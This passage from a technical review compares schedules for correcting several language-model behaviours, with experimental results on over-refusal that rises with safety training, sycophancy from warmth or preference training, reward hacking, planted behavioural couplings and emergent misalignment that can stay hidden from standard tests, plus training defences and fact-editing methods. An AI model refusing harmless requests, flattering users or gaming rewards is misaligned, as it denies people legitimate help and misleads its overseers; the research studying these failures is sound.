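| Qwen2.5, general data | 0.45 | 99.55 | 30.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5, matched data | 4.85 | 51.55 | 0 | 0.8 |

With the general data, Llama learned to refuse almost every harmful request, but it also refused 96% of school mathematics problems. The figures are approximate because the researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", but counting errors could not explain such a large change.

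Harmful requests contain a lot of harmless wording. A request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet and stealing documents, for example, contains the harmless words "office", "cabinet" and "documents". Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. Llama refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before training and all of them after training on the harmful data alone. When the harmful data had only a fifth of the weight, Llama refused 71%, or 45% if the requests were loosely reworded. The 248 matched examples were made the same way, which may be why they worked better than 22,000 general ones. Even so, Llama refused more than three times as many OR-Bench requests as it had originally.

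Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain this spread with gradients. A training step on prompt x with answer y changes the log-probabilities of the answers to another prompt x′ by about

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

η is the step size, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw token scores. A converts changes in those scores into changes in log-probabilities. K is the product of the gradients of the scores for the two prompts, so it measures how strongly training on one affects the other. Lu and colleagues applied this formula to the first token of an answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses. K was high between toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sounded toxic, and ordinary safety training barely changed it, so the refusal rates for both rose together.

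Before safety training, Lu and colleagues added a stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts. After ordinary safety training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34% of OR-Bench requests. Adding 250 harmless prompts to the training mix raised this to 53%, and using the same prompts in the earlier stage raised it to 71%. Safety scores stayed at 94% or 95%. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 59%, 59% and 85%, with safety between 91% and 93%. But the earlier stage also used 500 extra toxic prompts and a different loss, so the gain doesn't come only from using the harmless prompts earlier. A judge model preferred the resulting answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained model in only about 46% of comparisons.

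The trade-off between over-refusal and harmful answers varies across models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two (−0.03). On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones, while Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. These models differ in many ways, so the result doesn't contradict the before-and-after measurements, but it suggests that some developers have limited the side effect. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to most harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The earlier Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*.

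Training on harmless requests can also weaken refusals of harmful ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 runs on seven chat models. The rate of harmful answers rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Narrower data, such as mathematics problems, mostly changed the rate by a few points, but mathematics training raised one model's rate by 23 to 35 points.

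### Couplings that stay hidden

Refusal and over-refusal are easy to connect because the requests sound alike, but other links are harder to foresee. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer made more mistakes and were more sycophantic. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers planted a different fault in each of several models, then trained them to answer variants of a prompt the same way. Two versions of this training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test) by 55 and 49 points, but increased sycophancy by 19 and 10 points in the model where it had been planted.

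In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created links between behaviours to see how they form. They call it a behavioural coupling when fine-tuning a model on one behaviour also brings out another. In the first stage, they trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 documents about an invented character with two behaviours, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. Another is interested in quantum research and wants to conquer humanity, and a third loves owls and acacia trees.

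The second stage of training used 1,000 questions with answers that showed only the first behaviour, such as the rubber-duck style. The model was then tested for the second behaviour. The table gives the range across characters, based on 100 answers per condition or per prompt.

| Training | Answers showing the second behaviour |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| First behaviour only | 0% |
| Documents, then the first behaviour | 23–93% |
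| Documents, then a similar but different behaviour | 0–10% |
| Documents, then a prompt asking for the first behaviour | 45–56% |
| Documents, unlearning of the second behaviour, then the first behaviour | 0% |

After training on the documents alone, the models showed neither behaviour, and Qwen's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. Training on the rubber-duck style made the model discourage friendships only if it had already been trained on the documents. A developer who tested after each stage would have found the problem only after the second, although the first was also needed to produce it.

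Couplings can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a birthday present for school classmates. No document linked whisky to rubber ducks, but after training only on the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. Coupling can also work in only one direction. Training on the second behaviour brought out the first in at least 97% of answers for the other two characters, but never for Ducky.

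The researchers also added the internal direction for the first behaviour to the model's activations. This brought out the second behaviour even after they had removed any overlap between the two directions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research that found separate internal directions for sycophancy and truthfulness, but separate directions don't guarantee that a developer can correct flattery without affecting invention, or the reverse.

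Hahm and colleagues planted these links deliberately. In the owl lover's case, they told the model that wrote the documents to say that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Ordinary training data would seldom state a link so explicitly, and the researchers leave open whether similar links form in realistic pre-training. Unlearning the second behaviour prevented it from appearing, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew what to remove.

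### Emergent misalignment

The best-known side effect of narrow training is emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, which then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. One explanation is that becoming generally bad requires a smaller change to the parameters than writing insecure code but behaving well otherwise. Narrow training may also make the model forget its earlier safety training.

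Fine-tuning data can change other behaviours even when it looks harmless. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some of the examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the model confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm users' wrong answers, even to questions about capital cities and medicine that it could otherwise answer correctly. Data meant to improve a model's accuracy could easily have the same flaw of never showing a user who is wrong.

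The training method may also matter. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on the same harmless tasks. With 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, supervised fine-tuning and DPO made models agree more with statements that express manipulative or callous attitudes. Training with a penalty for moving away from the original model caused no significant change. But the penalty didn't clearly protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% with plain supervised fine-tuning.

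### Defences during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for ways to let a model learn a narrow task without becoming misaligned elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. These stand in for any narrow task that a customer might want to teach, so a good defence leaves the trained behaviour intact and prevents its spread to general questions. The main defences were:

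- a KL penalty, which keeps the model's token probabilities on the training data close to the original model's;
- a persona vector, a direction linked to "evil" answers that the researchers add to the activations during training so that the parameters don't have to learn it;
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training to be evil, so that it links the bad behaviour to that instruction;
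- interleaving, which adds 5% of ordinary helpful examples to the training data.

They also tested a version of interleaving that selects the examples. For each candidate answer, they compared the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, L_mis, with the loss of an aligned model, L_al, and computed

s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε),

where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. With losses of 0.9 and 0.6, for instance, s is about 0.5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring examples, which misaligned models find unusually hard to predict, but left out refusals because these made later answers less coherent.

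The percentages below are averages over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Random interleaving | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
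| Selected interleaving | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty and the persona vector prevented most of the spread, but the model also learned less of the narrow task. Selected interleaving did not reduce learning of the narrow task, but the model gave more incoherent answers than with the other two defences. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences between scores are unreliable.

Harmless tasks showed the same trade-off. In one, the model had to learn algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped. On the three harder levels, it reached 30% to 38% accuracy with plain training but at most 1% with the KL penalty. The penalty didn't hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, plain training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but adding a strong persona vector lowered it to 38%.

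Azarbal and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers when training Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice made the model's general behaviour slightly worse. Giving these examples more weight improved its general behaviour, but the model then learned less of the medical task. Of the seven methods, a KL penalty and DPO best balanced the two, though neither removed the trade-off.

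The number of added examples doesn't explain the disagreement, because Kaczér and colleagues' 5% amounted to about 270. However, they applied their penalty to the narrow task itself, where it directly resists learning, while Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs only to the added examples. Azarbal and colleagues also counted any answer that scored below 80 out of 100 as misaligned, whereas Kaczér and colleagues set the limit at 30. The content of the examples matters too. Azarbal and colleagues got better results from mixing when they used a more varied safety dataset, and in the mathematics experiment, only corrections about common divisors prevented false confirmations on that topic. Teaching a model to criticise weak business plans may therefore not stop it from agreeing with a patient's wrong self-diagnosis.

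A defence can also hide the problem from ordinary tests. *Conditional misalignment* found that after inoculation prompting or later training on harmless data, models could behave well on standard questions but still behave badly when a prompt resembled the original training data.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a side effect can get past a company's usual checks. OpenAI often tests small training changes separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates that model for release. In this case, the combined model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

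The model generally did well on the company's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But such trials partly measure users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. If users rate flattery highly, a trial that counts their ratings is unlikely to show that it is a fault.

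Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on malicious users and topics such as suicide. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It released the update despite the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release.

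OpenAI has not published sycophancy scores for each change separately, so its account doesn't show whether any one of them could have caused the problem alone.

### What couplings mean for each schedule

A joint run can improve or worsen a coupled behaviour that is outside the training mix. Honesty improved during instruction-following training in UltraFeedback, and over-refusal got worse during honesty training in the merging experiments. If a test shows that a behaviour has got worse, the developer can add training examples for it, ideally ones that closely resemble the data causing the problem.

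In sequential training, links between behaviours make faults harder to trace. Suppose a model starts discouraging friendships after the invention stage. The developer would suspect the invention data, but the earlier flattery stage may have created the link without any visible sign. Rerunning the invention stage from the copy saved after the flattery stage would reproduce the fault. The developer can instead run the invention stage on the original model, which is the control that Hahm and colleagues used. If the fault disappears, the flattery stage helped to cause it.

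Separate training has a similar weakness. Each copy could pass every test, but the merged model could still fail if one copy supplied the link and another brought out the behaviour. Hahm and colleagues didn't test merged models, so this is only a possibility, but it is a good reason to repeat every test after merging.

Whether behaviours are corrected together or one at a time, the tests after each change should also cover requirements that no correction targets. Some of those tests should use prompts that ask for the newly trained behaviour or resemble its training data, since ordinary questions may not reveal that a correction has affected other behaviour. Repeating the training with different random seeds also helps. In the experiments on harmless data, runs that differed only in their seed varied by up to 26 points in how often the model gave harmful answers.

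Each correction also needs a test for overshooting. Claude Sonnet 5 flattered users less than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which Anthropic describes as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

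## Which schedule does best on the same training budget?

Side effects can arise under any schedule, so they alone give a developer little reason to prefer one. The clearest evidence would come from experiments that change only the schedule and keep the model, data and number of updates the same. Few experiments come close, and their results disagree. Joint training beat sequential training by a wide margin in Fernando and colleagues' tests, while staged training did better in *Omni-Thinker* and *PilotRL*. Newer comparisons mostly covered skills such as mathematics, instruction following and classification. Some also included chat training, which is the closest to correcting behaviour because a reward model scores the answers for general quality. None of the newer comparisons measured flattery, fabrication or over-refusal.

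### Chat and mathematics with equal updates

The best-controlled test is in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. Cai, Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B on 8,523 mathematics problems and 7,544 chat prompts. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers. In the sequential runs, the model went through one set of prompts twice and then the other set twice, with no replay. In the joint run, every batch contained both kinds of prompt. Both schedules used the same batch size and number of passes, so each took around 480 updates.

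The settings still differed slightly. The sequential runs switched to a new reference model at the start of the second stage and applied no penalty for moving away from the reference during the mathematics stage. The joint run kept the original model as its reference and applied a small penalty throughout.

The table also covers Llama-3.1-8B. The chat score averages three tests and can be negative because one of them is scored from −100 to 100. The overall score averages 11 tests, including tests of instruction following and general knowledge, which these runs did not train.

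| Training | Qwen: mathematics | Qwen: chat | Qwen: overall | Llama: mathematics | Llama: chat | Llama: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 18.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| Even mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
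| Even mixture with PCGrad | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Even mixture with modular gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |

On Qwen, the chat score ended below that of chat-only training in both orders. A mathematics stage after chat lowered it from 47.9 to 41.0, and training on chat second brought it to only 38.3, 9.6 points below chat-only training. Mathematics lost 1.3 points to a later chat stage and, when trained second, ended 0.9 points below mathematics-only training. Cai and colleagues use "rigidity" for this reduced ability to learn a second domain. Bhandari and colleagues' DPO runs on helpfulness and harmlessness had a similar shortfall.

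Cai and colleagues attribute rigidity to low entropy, meaning that a model concentrates its probability on few of the possible next tokens. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. They used a version of GRPO that samples eight answers to each prompt and can learn only if those answers earn different rewards. If a model gives one of two possible openings a probability of 99%, all eight answers will open the same way about 92% of the time. At 50% each, that happens less than 1% of the time. A model that has just finished a mathematics stage may therefore produce too little variety to find better chat answers.

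Cai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the domain that keeps entropy high, which here is chat. But on Llama, training on mathematics after chat cut the chat score from 29.2 to −0.1, while training on chat after mathematics brought it to 31.0, slightly higher than chat-only training. So the advantage of training chat first holds for Qwen but not for Llama, and entropy can't be the whole explanation. Cai and colleagues observed that entropy and rigidity went together, but they did not vary entropy by itself to test whether it was the cause.

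On both models, the even mixture's overall score was between those of the two sequences. A developer who mixes the data gives up the benefit of the better order but avoids the risk of picking the worse one. That risk was larger on Llama, where the two orders ended 6.4 points apart.

The proportions of the mixture also matter. Across the mixtures that Cai and colleagues tried on Qwen, joint runs generally scored higher on chat and lower on mathematics than the sequences, although the even mixture scored slightly lower than both sequences on chat. More mathematics data steadily improved mathematics scores, but even a mixture with 90% mathematics scored lower than mathematics-only training. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a joint run on four domains with Qwen3-4B also scored lower than separate training, clearly in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and by less in code.

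The length of each stage in a sequence has a similar effect. Doubling the chat stage while keeping the mathematics stage that followed at its usual length raised Qwen's scores to 61.6 for mathematics and 47.2 for chat. This was the best result of any sequence, but it took about 50% more training. Doubling the mathematics stage as well brought chat back down to 40.3 and mathematics to 60.0.

Joint training had a clearer advantage when Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third domain. On Qwen, training on the plain mixture scored 44.6 overall. Training on chat, then mathematics, then instruction following scored 40.3. Starting with mathematics, then chat, then instruction following scored 20.2, and the mathematics score ended at 0.9. In that run, the model may have lost the expected answer format more than its mathematical skill. In preliminary runs, mathematics scores had collapsed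 during a later chat stage unless the mathematics reward also required the model to tag its reasoning and response in a fixed order.

### Gradient surgery in each part of the network

Modular gradient surgery applies PCGrad separately to each module, such as the attention block or the feed-forward block of one layer. It therefore detects conflicts within a module that a dot product over the whole network would miss, and it leaves modules without a conflict unchanged. If the dot product of two gradients is 4 in one module and −10 in another, the total is −6, so ordinary PCGrad changes the gradients in both modules, although only the second has a conflict.

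Compared with the plain mixture, the modular method raised the overall score by 4.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama. Ordinary PCGrad raised it by 3.8 and 4.2 points, so most of the gain came from gradient surgery in general. The improvement was mainly in chat, and Llama's mathematics score was slightly lower than with the plain mixture. The projections took about 163 seconds in a run of roughly 30 hours, but the method has to hold a separate gradient for each domain in memory.

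Xin and colleagues found that well-chosen fixed weights could match PCGrad in translation. Cai and colleagues' results are some evidence that this does not hold for reinforcement learning on chat and mathematics. No mixture they tried matched the best single-domain models, while the modular method beat chat-only training at chat and came within 1.3 points of mathematics-only training at mathematics. The modular method's benefit was less consistent with three domains, growing to 5.3 points on Llama but shrinking to 0.4 on Qwen, where ordinary PCGrad did worse than the plain mixture.

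### A cascade of three stages

In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) tracked Qwen3-4B through three successive reinforcement learning stages. Each stage made one pass through 8,000 prompts, with no replay.

| Latest stage | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| Instruction following | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 | 43.2 |
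| Chat | 48.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 | 43.5 |
| Mathematics | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 | 48.3 |

Instruction following gained 9.9 points in its own stage and later lost 1.9. Chat gained 6.6 points and later lost 1.3. The chat stage lowered mathematics by 4.6 points, but the mathematics stage more than made up for this, and the model finished slightly above one trained on mathematics alone (62.3 against 61.7). Damage to a skill may therefore matter little if the developer trains that skill later.

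When Zhang and colleagues swapped the last two stages, the overall score was again 48.3, with better chat and worse mathematics. A plain mixture scored 47.8. They don't say whether the mixture had the same number of updates, and the half-point difference is too small to favour either schedule. Modular gradient surgery raised the mixture's score to 49.3, a smaller gain than Cai and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, but three chat scores for one of their sequences are identical to scores that Cai and colleagues reported on partly different tests. These figures may have been copied by mistake, so it is safer to rely on the Qwen3-4B results.

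CARE-RL protects earlier stages without keeping their data. After each stage, it finds the main directions in which that stage changed the parameters. It then splits every later update into a part along those directions and a part perpendicular to them. It multiplies movement in the same direction as the earlier change by 1.2 and movement in the opposite direction by 0.2, and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. *LifeAlign* instead weakens movement both with and against the earlier change.

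The full method raised the sequence's overall score from 48.3 to 50.7, but only about half of the gain came from editing the updates. Zhang and colleagues also introduced a better reward model for chat, which chooses a way of judging each prompt before it scores the answers. On its own, the new reward model raised the score to 49.4, while the edited updates raised it to 49.5. The plain mixture scored 2.9 points below the full method, but it was trained without the new reward model, so the gap reflects both the schedule and the reward.

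### When the answer format decides the result

Two comparisons of supervised training reached opposite conclusions, largely because of how the model had to present its answers.

*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to check translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The model had to decide whether the translation was faithful, classify any error into one of 28 types, locate it and correct it. For example, a translation might contain f + g where the original has f · g.

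They trained models on all four tasks jointly, one after another without replay, or gradually, adding one task at a time while replaying the earlier ones. They also trained a separate model for each task. The first two columns of the table give F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds. The last two give accuracy.

| Training | Verdict | Error type | Location | Correction |
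|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.881 | 0.709 | 0.750 | 0.729 |
| Gradual with replay | 0.899 | 0.761 | 0.778 | 0.792 |
| Sequential, each task tested alone | 0.878 | 0.732 | 0.751 | 0.832 |
| Separate model for each task | 0.878 | 0.759 | 0.818 | 0.862 |

Gradual training with replay beat joint training on every task. The sequential model could no longer give all four answers together, although its scores in the table look competitive. After the second stage, it left out the verdict. After the third, it wrote the location of the error where the error type belonged, and after the fourth, it wrote the corrected statement there. It also scored 2.7 to 6.7 points lower than the separate models on the last three tasks, which resembles the rigidity in Cai and colleagues' runs.

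Wang and colleagues do not say how much training each schedule received. The joint model went through the data ten times. If each stage of the gradual schedule ran for as long, the model would have had far more training on the verdict task than in the joint run, and that extra training could explain the advantage of the gradual schedule.

In *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (Bhat, Dehkharghani and Erdem, 2026), the joint model was the one with format problems. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 3,400 Reddit posts to identify a mental health problem, the emotions expressed and whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The table gives micro-F1 scores on 425 test posts. For the problem and the sentiment, micro-F1 is the share of correct answers.

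| Training | Problem | Emotions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with separate questions | 0.619 | 0.293 | 0.565 |
| Problem, emotions, sentiment | 0.762 | 0.439 | 0.864 |
| Emotions, problem, sentiment | 0.626 | 0.605 | 0.946 |
| Joint, with one combined question | 0.195 | 0.545 | 0.774 |

Both sequences identified the problem and the sentiment better than the joint model did, but the joint model did better on emotions than the sequence that started with the problem. The joint model labelled about 390 of the 425 posts as anxiety and never correctly identified depression, bipolar disorder or suicidal posts.

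This comparison is unfair to joint training, because the joint model had to answer all three questions in a single reply. Even before training, the model identified the problem in 62% of posts when asked the questions separately but in under 1% when asked all three at once. A developer correcting flattery and over-refusal together would mix examples of each, without requiring every answer to show both corrections. A fairer joint run would have shuffled together the three sets of single questions.

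The comparison has other weaknesses. The sentiment scores are weak evidence because 94% of the test posts were negative. A model that always answered "negative" would have beaten the joint model and one of the sequences, and trailed the other by only three posts. Bhat and colleagues also trained for up to ten passes on the problem but only three on each other task, and ran each schedule once. They tested only two of the six possible orders to save computation, whereas *When Domains Interact* compared all six with a joint run.

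### Learning a rule and then its exception

Correcting over-refusal often means adding an exception to an earlier rule. The model has learned to refuse requests that sound dangerous, and now it must answer the harmless ones. A developer could teach the broad rule first and the exception later, or teach both together from the start.

Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, modelled this choice on a small scale using whole numbers. They first trained models to label multiples of 2 and 5 "positive" and multiples of 3 "negative". The training data left out multiples of 4, but most models labelled them "positive" too, as the rule for multiples of 2 implies. Park and Choi then trained the models to label multiples of 4 "negative" while replaying examples from the other groups. They left out ambiguous numbers such as 10 to keep the groups separate.

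One experiment compared a two-stage schedule, with 150 updates on each stage, to a direct schedule of 300 updates on the second stage's data alone. The direct schedule processed slightly more examples, 1,200 against 1,050, because its batches were larger. Learning the broad rule first and then revising it still often gave better results, though not for every model, nor consistently across full fine-tuning and LoRA. The second stage trained on all four groups jointly, so the result supports teaching a simpler lesson before joint training, not correcting one behaviour after another without replay.

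The exception also reduced accuracy on the remaining even numbers, and replay did not fully prevent this. Accuracy on those numbers fell when the second stage began and then partly recovered. It fell less on multiples of 5, which had the same "positive" label but were not part of the even-number rule. Park and Choi suggest that a model uses one internal computation for all the cases it treats alike, so a change meant for some of them affects the rest. They tested only the models' answers and did not locate such a computation.

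If the same happens with refusals, teaching a model to help with slugs would weaken its refusals most on harmful requests that sound similar. A developer should therefore test those requests separately after correcting over-refusal, because an average over all harmful requests could hide the change.

### Why the results disagree

The table brings the comparisons together. A dash means that a study did not measure the yardstick.

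| Study | Equal updates? | Replay? | Speed | Stability | Forgetting in the sequence | Better final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen | Yes | No | – | – | Chat 6.9 points or mathematics 1.3, depending on order | Mixture between the two orders |
| Cai and colleagues, Llama | Yes | No | – | – | Chat 29.3 points when first | Mixture between the two orders |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not stated | No | – | – | Instruction following 1.9 points, chat 1.3 | About equal |
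| Wang and colleagues | Not stated | Only in the gradual run | – | – | Combined answer format lost without replay | Gradual training with replay |
| Bhat and colleagues | Not stated | No | – | – | From a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 5.7 | Mostly sequential, against a weak joint run |
| Park and Choi | Yes | Yes | – | Sudden fall, then partial recovery | Greater for numbers related to the exception | Often the broad rule first |

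The speed column is empty because none of these studies set pass marks and measured how much training each schedule needed to reach all of them. A developer therefore can't tell from these results which schedule would correct three behaviours fastest.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Bhat and colleagues' joint run changed the answer format as well as the schedule, and Wang and colleagues' gradual run may have had extra training. But the results would probably differ even in perfectly matched experiments, and a formula in *Sim+Real* (2026), a paper on models of physical systems, helps to explain why. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of two corrections, η for the step size and λ for the weight of A in a joint run. A small joint step changes the loss on A by about

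−η · ( λ·|g_A|² + (1 − λ)·g_A · g_B ),

while a step on B alone changes it by about −η · g_A · g_B. The joint step includes a term that always lowers A's loss, so it can still improve A when the gradients conflict. A step on B alone has no such term and makes A worse.

This advantage for joint training is not decisive, because the sequence also includes steps on A alone, which lower A's loss faster than joint steps do. If the gradients barely change between steps, one step on A followed by one on B moves the parameters by −η·(g_A + g_B), and two joint steps with equal weights move them by the same amount. With plain gradient descent on a matched budget, the schedules therefore differ only because the gradients change as the model learns. The schedules should be nearly equivalent when stages are short and changes are small. In a long stage on B, the model can move far from where it learned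 A, with no training on A to counter the movement. The longer mathematics stage that lowered Qwen's chat score from 47.2 to 40.3 fits this explanation.

The schedules also give similar results when the corrections change different parameters. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) describes a method with two training stages, each with its own adapter blocks. On LLaMA2-7B, the researchers trained question answering and summarisation in both orders, and alternated between them after every pass through the data. Question-answering scores ranged only from 70.3 to 70.5, and summarisation scores from 40.7 to 40.9. Training one stage's blocks leaves the other's unchanged, although it can still alter how the model behaves when all the blocks work together.

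Giving each schedule the same number of updates also doesn't guarantee that each gets its best settings. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high for mathematics as for chat, which is easy in separate stages but harder in a single run. The results of a joint run depend on the proportions of its mixture, and most of these studies report only one mixture. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) notes a similar lack of detailed comparisons between mixed training and separate training followed by merging. One schedule may therefore do better only because its developers found better settings for it.

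## What happens as the number of corrections grows?

Most of the experiments so far involved two to six corrections. Researchers who work with larger numbers usually make much smaller corrections, such as changing single facts by the thousand, repairing particular errors in reasoning, or removing one book after another from a model's memory. None of these imposes a behavioural requirement, but the researchers still have to choose whether to make the corrections together or one at a time, and some kinds of damage become visible only after many corrections.

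### Editing facts in the weights

Model editing changes chosen weights directly so that a model gives a new answer. The editing methods discussed here mostly treat a weight matrix W as a lookup table. Suppose a model names the wrong person as the head of a company. The key k is the model's activation at the last token of the company's name, and W turns it into a value Wk that helps determine the answer. The method finds a value v that would produce the right name, then changes W so that it maps k to v.

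MEMIT, a widely used editor, chooses the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖².

The columns of K and V are the keys and new values for all the edits in a batch. K₀ holds keys for a sample of facts that should stay the same, and λ sets how strongly to protect them. A formula gives the best Δ directly.

A developer can make the edits one at a time, all in one batch, or in successive batches, each applied to the model that resulted from the previous batch. A single batch corresponds to joint training, and the other two are sequential.

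### One large batch or several small ones

In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) made 4,096 edits to one layer of Llama-3-8B. Four successive batches of 1,024 gave the best overall results and a single batch of 4,096 gave the worst, although larger batches disturbed neighbouring facts less. However, they had tuned λ on batches of 1,024, which may have favoured that size. They also counted an edit as successful if the new answer was merely more probable than the old one.

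Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let the model write freely and had another model judge the answer. This was stricter than earlier tests, which had fed the model the correct answer token by token and cut off its output at the right length. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch and got sharply worse as the batches shrank. FT-M, a fine-tuning method, did best with one edit at a time and much worse in larger batches.

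Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how each method computes its update. FT-M lowers the total loss on the batch, so it can leave some edits unfinished if others improve enough. MEMIT works out the new value for each fact separately before combining them, so the facts don't compete at that step. With successive batches, however, MEMIT's formula has no term for the facts it has already edited, just as the loss for correction B in the two-parameter example had no term for correction A. When the researchers applied five batches of 20 edits, the first batch's success rate fell sharply as they added the others, and the later batches also worked less well.

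Neither batched nor one-at-a-time editing was usable at scale. After 1,000 edits, scores were below 30% at every batch size tested. FT-M, the method that worked best in sequence, scored 22.9% with one edit at a time, compared with 92.5% on the older kind of test. It scored 0.4% on unrelated questions, which the edits should not have affected, so editing had ruined most of what the model knew.

Work from 2026 has not settled how batch size affects editing. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) reports that most editors get worse as batches grow because the edits become entangled. Its method disturbed other facts less when edits were made in small successive batches, the opposite of what Yoon and colleagues found for neighbouring facts. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that editors did worse with ten edits per step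 than with one. AlphaEdit, a newer editor than MEMIT, had a success rate on Llama-3-8B of 90.2% with single edits and 82.2% with batches. But the batched runs made 5,000 edits in total and the single-edit runs 4,000, so batch size may not explain the whole difference.

Xu and colleagues also propose an update called MOSE. Most editors add a change to the matrix with each edit, and these additions can eventually make it far larger. MOSE instead multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal one, which rotates or reflects every output without changing its length. For example, it can turn an output of (3, 4) into (5, 0), but not into (6, 8). The matrix's overall size and its condition number, which measures how unevenly it stretches different inputs, therefore stay the same after any number of edits. MOSE's success rates in the same two tests were 98.9% and 94.2%.

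Keeping the matrix's norm constant doesn't by itself preserve the facts the model has already learned. A 90-degree rotation also preserves every length, but it changes almost every output. The rotation used in MOSE must therefore fit the new facts while leaving the outputs for a sample of old ones nearly unchanged.

### Remembering earlier edits

A sequence of edits can give exactly the same result as a single batch if the editor keeps the right record of the past. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, first compared the two schedules on Llama-3-8B. MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 single edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. They then derived an update that closes the gap:

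new W = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ A⁻¹,

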